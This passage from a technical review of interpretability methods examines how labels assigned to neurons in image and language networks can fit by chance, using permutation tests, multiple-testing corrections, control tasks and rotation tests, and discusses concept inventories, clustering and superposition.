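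A neuron's overall firing rate also matters when researchers report how often it responds to its own concept. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) lists an image-classifier neuron labelled "car" that activated on 100% of car images and 66% of other images. If one image in ten showed a car, only about 14% of the images that activated the neuron would contain one. The neuron's activations were significantly higher on cars (p = 0.006), so it probably does respond to something about them, but a significant difference can be too small to make the label useful.

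### How a search finds lucky formulas

The chance formula gives the expected score of one label chosen in advance. A search tries many labels and keeps the one with the highest score, which will usually be above that expected score even if the neuron fires at random.

Take another invented text of 1,000 tokens, made up of 100 different words that each occur ten times. A neuron fires on 50 tokens at random. On average, each word gets half a firing, but the firings won't be evenly spread. In a typical outcome, one word gets three, seven words get two, 33 get one and 59 get none. A search that joins the luckiest words with OR would produce these scores:

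| Words in the formula | Firings covered | False alarms | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 3/57 = 0.05 |
| 3 | 7 | 23 | 7/73 = 0.10 |
| 5 | 11 | 39 | 11/89 = 0.12 |
| 8 | 17 | 63 | 17/113 = 0.15 |

The score almost triples as the formula grows, even though there is no real pattern to explain. A researcher might mistake this steady improvement for evidence that the neuron responds to a complex mixture of words.

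As explained earlier, adding an OR clause raises the IoU if the clause's ratio of firings to false alarms is higher than the current IoU. If the current IoU is 0.1 and a new word occurs ten times, one firing is enough, because one firing and nine false alarms give a ratio of 0.11. A neuron that fires at random on 5% of tokens has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of firing at least once in ten occurrences. So about 40% of such words would improve the formula even if none of them were related to the neuron.

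Common words are much less likely to enter a formula by chance. For a word that occurs 100 times to raise an IoU of 0.1, the neuron must fire on at least ten of those occurrences, and a neuron firing at random would reach that number for only about 3% of such words. Rare words in a formula therefore deserve the most suspicion. "Basket" and "TV" in the formula for neuron 99 may be chance matches, since beam search could choose them from several thousand concepts.

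An exclusion can also raise the IoU by chance. Suppose the neuron fires on 20% of the inputs that a formula covers. If an AND NOT clause removes ten of these inputs at random, there is an 11% chance that the neuron fires on none of them. The IoU then rises because the clause has removed only false alarms.

In a larger dataset, each rare word would add less to the score. If the text had 10,000 tokens and the neuron fired on 500 of them, a word on which it fired three times by chance would score only 3/507, or 0.006. But the rule for accepting a new clause would be the same, so a long formula could still include meaningless words, making parts of the label wrong even if the IoU was roughly right.

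### Testing a million pairs

Significance tests have the same problem when researchers apply them to many neurons and concepts at once. A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a match at least as good as the observed one. BERT has about 10,000 neurons, counting its embeddings, so testing each against 100 tags would take about a million tests. Even if no neuron were related to any tag, a threshold of p < 0.001 would produce about 1,000 false labels, and nearly one neuron in ten would have at least one.

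The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false label below 5% across the million pairs, a pair would need p < 0.00000005 to receive a label. This would allow few false labels, but it would also leave many neurons with weak, real preferences unlabelled.

False-discovery control is more lenient, because it limits the share of accepted labels that are false. If 5,000 of the million pairs pass at p < 0.001, chance could account for about 1,000 of them, or one in five. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual method, tightens the threshold until the expected share of false labels falls to a chosen level, such as 5%. This suits a survey of a whole network, where a few errors matter less than they would in a claim about one neuron. The chi-squared filter in the Llama 3 study used a threshold of 0.05, which would pass about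 330 of the 6,600 candidate neurons by chance. It kept 5,228. The number that passed by chance could be higher than 330, because the candidates had already been selected as the neurons that appeared most often for some tag.

Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong. They often are for text, because most simple tests treat every token as independent evidence.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how well a label could fit by chance. Researchers shuffle the annotations so they no longer match the activations, repeat the whole search, and record the best score. They do this many times. If the real label's score doesn't beat nearly all the shuffled scores, its fit could easily be due to chance. Each shuffled search has the same opportunities to find a lucky formula as the real one, so researchers don't need to work out how many formulas the search considered.

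The result depends on what gets shuffled. Suppose a neuron fires only on the word "is", which occurs 30 times in a text of 1,000 tokens, so all 30 firings are on verbs. The text has 100 verbs in total and 400 different words, of which 40 are verbs. Shuffling the tags token by token would put about three firings on verbs, and 30 out of 30 would practically never happen, so the label "verb" would seem beyond doubt.

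Shuffling by word type gives a more sensible answer. It assigns the tags at random to the 400 words, and every occurrence of a word gets the same tag. "Is" would be tagged as a verb in one shuffle out of ten, and all 30 firings would then be on verbs again. The neuron's perfect record is therefore weak evidence that it responds to verbs in general. If it had fired on 20 different verbs and nothing else, almost no shuffle would match that record. Selectivity, which Antverg and Belinkov used to detect memorisation by probes, rests on similar reasoning.

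Shuffling by sentence accounts for activations that come in runs. The quotation cell that Karpathy and colleagues found stays on for a whole quotation, so 200 firings may come from only a few quotations. If those quotations happened to contain many pronouns, a token-by-token shuffle would greatly exaggerate the evidence for the label "pronoun". Moving each sentence's tags as a block to another sentence of the same length preserves the runs. This gives a fairer estimate of the evidence, but it can't show that the neuron responds to pronouns themselves. If quotations really do contain more pronouns than other text, the label will pass the test even though the neuron tracks quotation marks.

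### Testing labels on new data

Testing on held-out data reveals formulas that fit only by luck. In the example with 100 words, the eight-word formula holds on 80 of every 1,000 tokens. The neuron fires at random, so the formula's expected IoU would fall from 0.15 to about 0.03 on a new text of the same kind.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating a label on data that wasn't used to produce it. Mu and Andreas report IoUs for the same sentence pairs they used to search for formulas. The sentences they wrote to mislead the network are a kind of test on new data, but they cover only a few neurons.

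*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) describes a check of this kind on 64 neurons in an image classifier, which confirmed only half the labels. A label counted as confirmed if its neuron activated on at least 80% of new pictures of the concept from Google Images. For 29 of the 32 confirmed labels, activations were also significantly higher on the concept's pictures than on others. However, the 80% rule doesn't account for how often the neuron activates on other pictures. One confirmed label was "snowy mountain", for a neuron that activated on 95% of snowy mountains and 53% of other pictures.

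Testing a label on held-out data doesn't show whether its score is better than chance. A neuron that fires at random half the time will have an IoU of about 0.375 with a label that holds on 60% of inputs, and about the same score on new data. A high score on held-out data rules out overfitting, but we still have to compare the score with the neuron's firing rate.

Another option is to test random labels alongside the real ones, as *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) did for image classifiers. They gave each label to an image generator and calculated a score called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen ordinary control image. An unrelated label should score about 0.5.

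They first tried the method on output neurons, each of which stands for a known class. The correct class names averaged 0.98 to 0.99 in four networks, and random ones averaged 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested labels for neurons in the second-to-last layer, where the correct labels are unknown. Labels from two existing methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96 in six networks. Those from a third, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, close to the score of random labels. The test may be partly at fault, because MILAN often gives vague descriptions such as "white areas", which an image generator can't illustrate well.

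### Comparing with an untrained network

A label can also fit because of the network's design rather than anything it learned. An untrained language network has random weights, but it assigns a vector to each word, and the same word usually gets similar activations wherever it occurs. A neuron in that network that happens to have high activations on "is", "has" and "said" will overlap with the label "verb".

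Researchers can estimate how often a label fits by chance by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If "verb" neurons are as common there as in the trained network, finding them is not evidence of what the network learned in training. The two networks should have matching firing rates, because a difference in rates could by itself cause a difference in IoU.

Bau and colleagues included an untrained network in their comparison of image classifiers and followed another network through training. Neurons for objects and parts of objects began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, so those labels must depend on what the network learned. A different network, trained to colour black-and-white pictures, had almost no neurons for colours. This is also reassuring, because a method that assigned labels at random would probably have found some.

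### Rotating the neurons

Even a label that depends on training may have little to do with the individual neuron. A layer with 256 neurons describes each input by 256 numbers, but 256 different mixtures of those numbers could hold the same information. If most mixtures matched a concept as well as the neurons do, there would be no reason to label neurons in particular. Bau and colleagues note that an earlier study found no difference in this respect between single neurons and random combinations of them.

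They tested the idea on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier that had learned to recognise scenes. They replaced its activations f(x) with

r = Q f(x)

where Q is a random rotation, so that each of the 256 new numbers is a mixture of all the old ones. No information is lost, because multiplying by the transpose of Q recovers the original activations. They then searched for labels as before and counted how many different concepts had at least one match.

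The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports ten full rotations for each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of matched concepts fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more matches.

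The longer account also reports a test of whether the network could still use the rotated activations. After the layers above were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, compared with 50.3% before retraining. So a network can do its task almost equally well whether or not its neurons match concepts people recognise.

The rotation result is strong evidence that these neurons are special directions in the layer. The remaining 20% is not a reliable estimate of how many labels are false, because it is based on a count of distinct concepts rather than neurons, and because a random mixture may really respond to a concept if several of the neurons in it do.

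The same test would be especially useful for the hidden states of language models. In a feed-forward block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect training to put meaningful information in single neurons. That reason is weaker for a transformer's hidden state, which mostly passes through matrices that could absorb a rotation. A linear probe trained without penalties on the whole layer can undo any rotation by adjusting its weights, so its accuracy doesn't show whether single neurons hold meaningful information.

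### A null model for neurons that prefer one concept

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) proposed a statistical test for whether a neuron prefers one concept to the others. The title refers to the idea in neuroscience that a brain cell might respond only to one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner applied the test to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital emergency records as the data and diagnosis codes as the concepts.

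The method starts with the mutual information between each neuron and each concept. It then finds the share of all neurons that do at least as well as neuron i on concept j, and converts this share into a surprisal:

surprisal(i, j) = −log(share of neurons that do at least as well)

If only one neuron in 1,000 does as well, the surprisal is high. The neuron's selectivity for a concept is that concept's share of its total surprisal over all the concepts. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a probe.)

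The null model describes what selectivity would look like if no neuron preferred any concept. Knauer and Rodner assume that the mutual information scores are independent across neurons and that each neuron's surprisals are independent across concepts. The probability of a selectivity of at least s is then

P = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

where C is the number of concepts. With 20 concepts, a neuron that gets half its surprisal from one of them has a probability of 0.5¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. That sounds conclusive, but the network has 2,304 neurons. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability by 2 × 2,304 × 20, with the 2 allowing for separate tests of surprisal and selectivity. The corrected p-value is 0.18, so the preference could easily be an accident.

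Knauer and Rodner looked for the neuron and concept with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each of four prediction tasks:

| Task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
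| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Only two of the four winners were significant. The neuron in the last row has the highest possible surprisal because it ranked first of all 2,304 neurons for transport accidents. Some neuron has to rank first, so this isn't evidence that the label fits. The top neuron's share is 1/2,304, and the correction multiplies it by 2 × 2,304 × C, which always gives more than 1, so in practice only selectivity can make a result significant, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

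Their assumption of independence is doubtful, since neurons in the same layer are related and so are many diagnoses. It would be just as doubtful for grammar, where every past-tense verb is also a verb. A later study, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), replaced the formula with a permutation test. Each shuffle reassigns complete sets of diagnoses to different records, so diagnoses that tend to occur together still do. A neuron and concept count as a match only if their score beats the highest scores that the shuffles produce anywhere in the network. This corrects for the number of comparisons without assuming they are independent.

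With this stricter test, fewer than 1% of the neurons in a newer version of TabPFN were significantly linked to a specific concept. Both studies tested only tabular models, so we can't assume the figure holds for language models. The same procedure could be used on language models if the shuffles moved word types or sentences rather than single tokens.

### When the label is nearly right

A label can fit a neuron far better than chance and still be too narrow or too broad. This would happen if a neuron for all verbs were labelled "past-tense verb", or a neuron for past-tense verbs were labelled "verb". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore asked whether researchers can use existing scores to distinguish correct labels from such labels. They gathered 18 scores, covering 19 earlier studies, in a common framework called NeuronEval.

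They put each score through two tests, and a sound score should fall in both. The missing-labels test deletes each of the correct label's positive annotations with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive annotations to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad.

Rare concepts make this harder than it sounds. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on ten tokens out of 10,000 and 0 on the rest, and a label matches it perfectly:

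| Score | Correct label | Half the annotations missing | Twice as many annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Difference of averages | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the tokens are inactive and unlabelled in every case. Deleting half the annotations hardly lowers the difference of averages, because the mean activation stays at 1 on labelled tokens and rises only to 0.0005 on the others. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that this kind of imbalance explains most of the failures.

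They ran the tests on real neurons and probes from image and language models, as well as on simulated neurons. A score had to fall by more than 0.001 to count as falling for a given neuron, and it passed overall if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. These are some of the results for the real neurons and probes:

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passed? |
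|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | No |
| Difference of averages | 60% | 99% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | No |

The only other scores that passed were cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Both CoSy scores failed the missing-labels test, so although CoSy can detect a random label, it may miss one that is too narrow.

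The last row of the table matters most for language models. To save effort, Bills and colleagues judged their GPT-4 descriptions partly on the inputs that activated each neuron most and partly on random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random. Correlation then failed, because half the sample contained only strong activations and the score behaved more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is why another study found fairly low F1-scores for some descriptions that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly.

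The difference of averages failed in NeuronEval, which compares labels for a fixed neuron. This doesn't discredit the ranking method that Antverg and Belinkov built on the measure, because their method compares neurons for a fixed tag. But it is a reason not to use the measure to decide whether a neuron is for verbs or only for past-tense verbs.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score separated correct labels from incorrect ones, using neurons whose function they already knew, such as output neurons for known classes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, the difference of averages 0.70 and recall 0.67. Correlation may have done better than IoU because it uses the size of the activations, which IoU discards by applying a threshold.

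As Oikarinen and colleagues note, passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. IoU passed both, but an unrelated label can still have a high IoU if the neuron fires often. The tests check that damaging a correct label lowers its score, but not whether an incorrect label can score high.

### How many labels are actually false?

Nobody appears to have measured how often part-of-speech labels or logical formulas would fit neurons in language networks by chance. This is odd, because significance tests are common elsewhere in the study of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 15 works that use such tests, and says that tests of concept-based explanations typically check whether the concepts carry more information than randomly sampled ones.

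The closest figures come from image classifiers. Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 images that most activated a neuron and asked whether its label described most of the highlighted areas. The test included only neurons that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions. The longer account reports that, in the last layer, people accepted 86% of scene labels but only 39% of texture labels.

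So people rejected at least 29% of the automatic labels in each of these layers, even though people could describe the neurons. The true error rate may be higher, because checking only the strongest examples measures recall, and a label that was too broad would have passed. It may also be lower, because people may have rejected some labels that fitted the neuron's weaker activations. These results don't give a rate for grammatical tags, which come in much smaller sets and apply to words rather than image regions.

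Researchers could fairly easily estimate how often a linguistic label would fit a neuron by chance. Suppose a search with real tags labels 300 of a layer's neurons, and the same search with tags shuffled by word type labels 30 on average. About 10% of the real labels could then be due to chance. When each label is a single tag, each repetition requires only counting, so researchers could run hundreds of shuffles on activations they have already recorded.

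## Do the labels reflect the network or the chosen set of concepts?

A neuron can overlap with "verb" far more than chance would predict and still respond to something else, because verbs differ from other words in many ways. English verbs often end in "-ed" or "-ing", rarely begin a sentence and frequently come just before "the". A few, such as "is" and "said", are very common. A neuron that tracked one of these properties could fire mostly on verbs, and a search restricted to parts of speech would label it "verb".

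### Telling a verb neuron from its rivals

To separate "verb" from a rival description, researchers need words on which the two descriptions disagree:

| Rival description | Test items | What a verb neuron should do |
|---|---|---|
| One of a list of words, such as "is" and "said" | Verbs missing from the probing dataset, such as "bamboozle" | Fire on them |
| Ends in "-ed" | "went" and "wicked" | Fire only on "went" |
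| Second word of a sentence | "Dogs bark" and "Dog owners complain" | Fire on "bark" but not on "owners" |
| Likely to come before "the" | "slept" and "on" | Fire only on "slept" |
| Common word | Verbs and other words that are equally frequent | Fire only on the verbs |
| Describes an action | "seem" and "arrival" | Fire only on "seem" |

A neuron that appears to detect a part of speech may instead respond to which word is likely to come next, especially in a model trained to predict the next word. For example, verbs such as "take" and prepositions such as "on" both often precede a noun phrase, so a neuron that helps to predict "the" would fire on many verbs and prepositions alike.

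Words that can be two parts of speech can test several rival explanations of a neuron's firing at once. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) happens to include a suitable pair of sentences, "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". "Blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second, but its spelling, overall frequency and position are the same. A neuron that fires only on the verb must depend on context. It might still be responding to the word "can", so the test also needs sentences such as "headlights blind drivers".

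Researchers can also put a word in a role it hardly ever has. *Verbing Weirds Language (Models)* (2024) tested five language models with prompts such as "If I asked you to day it". It tested the models' answers, but the same prompts would work for testing neurons. If a neuron fired on "day" in this prompt but not in "a long day", its behaviour would be much harder to explain as a response to a list of words, because a list of common verbs wouldn't include "day".

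Testing with invented words rules out memorised word lists as an explanation, but the words can still have telltale endings. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) avoided this by rejecting invented words that ended in a suffix, which left verbs such as "restruct" and "actrace".

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two probes for sentence structure on ordinary text and tested them on grammatical sentences containing invented words. Both probes did worse on these sentences with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For one probe, the share of grammatical links it recovered fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes had relied partly on the meanings of words, but the drop could also be because the models handle unfamiliar strings badly.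 So if a neuron fires consistently on invented verbs, that is good evidence for the label "verb", but if it doesn't fire, the result is ambiguous.

### Control tasks

A probe brings a further rival explanation, because it may simply have memorised a list of words and their usual tags, which was often nearly as accurate as the LCA probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise such a list by giving it a task that it can't solve in any other way:

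1. Draw a random tag for each word type in the corpus, choosing common tags more often than rare ones.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context. If "walk" draws "preposition", it is a preposition everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on other sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

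The probe can only guess the random tag of a word missing from its training data, so the share of test words that appear in that data limits its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang used 45 part-of-speech tags, about 40,000 training sentences from the Penn Treebank (a standard annotated corpus of English) and the first layer of ELMo. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer. They also tried restricted versions of both, which had to compress the activations to ten numbers before predicting a tag. The accuracies were:

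| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to ten numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of ten units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes predict the real tags almost equally well, but the one with the large hidden layer can also memorise random tags for nearly all the words. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer made memorisation harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Probes are also often restrained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their inputs and hidden units during training, but this didn't reliably help.

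They also tested probes that predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was right on 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7.

### What selectivity can and cannot show

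Low selectivity doesn't show that a network lacks a category, because selectivity depends heavily on the probe. On the same activations, the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 and the probe with 1,000 hidden units had a selectivity of 4.5.

Comparing layers with one kind of probe is more informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which would help the probe predict the tag. This is plausible, because accuracy on the random tags was six points lower on the second layer. But that drop accounts for all of the gain in selectivity, so the gain isn't direct evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

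High selectivity is evidence only that a probe has not memorised individual words. Suppose a probe relies entirely on a few neurons that detect the endings "-ed", "-ing" and "-ly". It will predict many real tags correctly but do badly on the control task, because the random tags have nothing to do with spelling. Its selectivity will be high even though none of the neurons represents "verb". A probe that relied on a word's position or general meaning could also be selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates the evidence by treating high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property.

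Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task itself. It gives "love" a single tag, although the English word can be a noun or a verb. The task's best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of learning a language.

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that researchers should ask how easily grammatical information can be extracted from activations, not whether the activations contain it. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to any two different sentences, so in principle one could recover the whole sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues say that ease of extraction still needs a precise definition.

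One set of experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, whose vectors ignore context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. Most of the information needed for tagging therefore comes from the word itself, so average scores for parts of speech are a poor way to detect a grammatical category. Scores for ambiguous words alone would be more useful.

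*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem. A probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by this gap, it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The network can give a probe some help with the random tags too, because the activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random tag. This contradicts the control task's assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags.

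A single subtraction also doesn't show how much control scores vary. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared controls that used random labels with controls that used random directions, and found that their scores differed more in spread than in average. Repeating the control task with new random tags would show how large selectivity needs to be to be meaningful.

### The same neuron in different texts

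A neuron can also seem to mean different things in different texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT's final layer. They took the activations from the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

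Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing which groups were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the random groups. But they also found one in 82% of the groups that scored highest along a random direction, which mixes all the neurons. In this test, BERT's neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them, unlike the AlexNet neurons in Bau and colleagues' rotation test.

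Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this geometrically. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction have a different topic in each dataset. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. For a grammatical label, that would mean checking whether a verb neuron found in news reports also fires on verbs in novels and questions.

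### Concepts missing from the inventory

More text won't help if the right concept is missing from the inventory. This is why Mu and Andreas got "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" for a neuron that detects vertical rails. They inspected 128 neurons in their image classifier and judged that 88 responded to something meaningful. For 28 of these 88, nearly a third, the pictures had something visible in common but the words in the formula were not obviously related, so a reader who saw only the formula could easily have missed the pattern.

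In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user list any concepts, and a separate image model marks where each one appears in the pictures. The usual search then builds formulas from these markings. The user can then see how much a label depends on the annotations.

A neuron's label can depend a great deal on how the concepts were marked in the pictures. La Rosa and Gilpin first replaced the human markings with a model's, keeping the neurons, pictures and list of concepts the same. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and compared the concepts in the two sets of formulas. The overlap was 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56%, from the lowest range to the highest. Labels were least stable for the strongest activations, which people usually inspect to interpret a neuron. Some differences were minor, such as "CD player" in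 one formula and "video player" in the other. In other cases, both formulas missed a visual pattern that the list had no name for.

An unsuitable dataset harmed the labels more. La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a network trained to identify species of birds. When they labelled its neurons using a general collection of annotated scenes, the labels included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are far above the average of 0.052 for the strongest activations in that test, but the labels do little to explain how the network recognises birds. When they instead used pictures of birds and a list of species, colours and body parts, participants in a study of 100 people rated the formulas' relevance at 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.51 for the labels from general scenes.

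Users can also add a concept after seeing a poor label. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the search described it with the concept "trade name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new formula included them and had a higher IoU. They argue that users can't impose their guesses on a neuron this way, because the search drops any concept that fits less well than the alternatives. However, each added concept gives the search another chance to fit the neuron by luck, so the final label needs testing on new pictures.

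La Rosa and Gilpin worked only with images, but linguists also have more than one set of concepts to choose from. Sajjad and colleagues show several sets of tags for the words in the example sentence about Obama and Netanyahu. "In" and "of" are prepositions and "capital" is a noun, but all three have the same semantic tag, for words that express a relation. If a neuron fired on just these three words, a search over parts of speech would label it "preposition" and a search over semantic tags would label it "relation". The semantic label would fit better, but a researcher who used only parts of speech would miss it.

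### Starting from the activations

Researchers can avoid choosing the concepts in advance by grouping words according to their activations and then asking what the words in each group have in common. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did this with about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles. For each layer, they repeatedly merged the most similar groups until 1,000 remained. Three annotators examined 279 groups from the final layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful.

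Few of these clusters matched traditional grammatical categories. Of the 174 labels the annotators used, 152 were about meaning, 11 about surface form such as capital letters, 10 about morphology and 1 about syntax. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, although a part-of-speech tagger labels both "cardinal number".

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters in the final layer with standard tags. They counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. About 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation, and no other set of tags matched more than 10%. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the share of clusters that matched one to 50%. Some of the unmatched clusters mixed several verb forms, or contained compound words, which no tag described.

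Clustering results also depend on the researchers' choices. The standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave unreliable results, so Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 by trial. To save memory, they left out function words such as "the" and "of", and words that occurred more than ten times. This removed many of the words for which grammatical categories matter most, and may partly explain why so many labels concerned meaning. Their part-of-speech labels also came from a tagger built on BERT, which could make the match with BERT's own clusters look better than it is.

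The clusters describe whole vectors rather than neurons, but they can supply new concepts for neuron methods. Using LCA, Dalvi and colleagues needed 19 neurons to identify a cluster of Muslim names and 74 to identify the standard semantic tag "person". They interpret the 19 as specialised neurons, but a narrower group of words may be easier to identify with few neurons, as with the names of months.

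### The case for standard tags

Researchers use clustering to avoid relying on a preset list of concepts, but they often name the resulting clusters from such a list. *ConceptX* (2022) automatically labels clusters with parts of speech and other standard concepts wherever they fit, which leaves less for people to annotate. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) also uses standard tags to compare clusters from different models.

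Such comparisons are a strong reason to keep the tags. A part of speech has a published definition that anyone can apply to a new text, model or language. Pimentel and colleagues could compare eleven languages because the same tagging scheme covers them all. A label that someone invents after looking at one network's clusters has no independent definition, so people may disagree about whether it applies elsewhere.

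Choosing the tags in advance also lets researchers discover that a tag doesn't fit. If "verb" fits a neuron badly, the neuron doesn't follow the grammarian's category. The 30% match in BERT is a result of this kind, and it required a standard set of tags. A label written to suit a neuron's strongest examples will nearly always fit them, so that fit is much weaker evidence. The benefit of fixed tags depends on reporting the bad fits, though, because the search returns a tag even when none fits well.

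### Showing that a network uses a category

A network that uses a grammatical category should apply what it learns about a word in one construction to others. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) tested this with grammatical gender in French. The study added an invented noun to small language models and trained them on a few examples in which only the article showed whether the noun was masculine or feminine. The models then predicted the correct forms of adjectives and participles, which had not appeared with the noun in training, so a memorised list of word combinations couldn't explain the result.

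Current large models also handle invented words well. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash each used context to sort 40 invented verbs into verbs of transfer and verbs of accompanied motion without a mistake. But the context also revealed the verbs' meanings, and such results don't show which neurons were involved.

Researchers could test whether a neuron represents gender as a category by combining the French experiment with an intervention. They would teach a model the gender of an invented noun through articles alone and check that a supposed gender neuron responds to the noun. They would then set the neuron's activation to its usual value for the other gender. If the neuron represents gender as a category, the predicted adjectives and participles should both switch gender, while the noun's number and meaning stay the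 same. If only the adjectives switch, the neuron probably affects adjective endings rather than gender in general. Researchers would need to test many nouns and make the same change to other neurons as a control.

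## What is a label worth when a neuron responds to several things?

A neuron could pass every test for the label "verb" and still respond to something else, such as French words. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds a causal condition, that changing the neuron's activation must affect the model's behaviour for each concept. Most studies look only at which inputs activate the neuron. A single label for a polysemantic neuron can correctly describe some of what the neuron responds to and still leave out most of it.

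### Three features in two neurons

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may track more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons, so not every feature can have a neuron to itself. Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, both hidden-state dimensions that can be negative, and it has to record whether a word is a verb, whether it is French and whether it is capitalised. Each property gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. A word's activations are the sum of the arrows for its properties:

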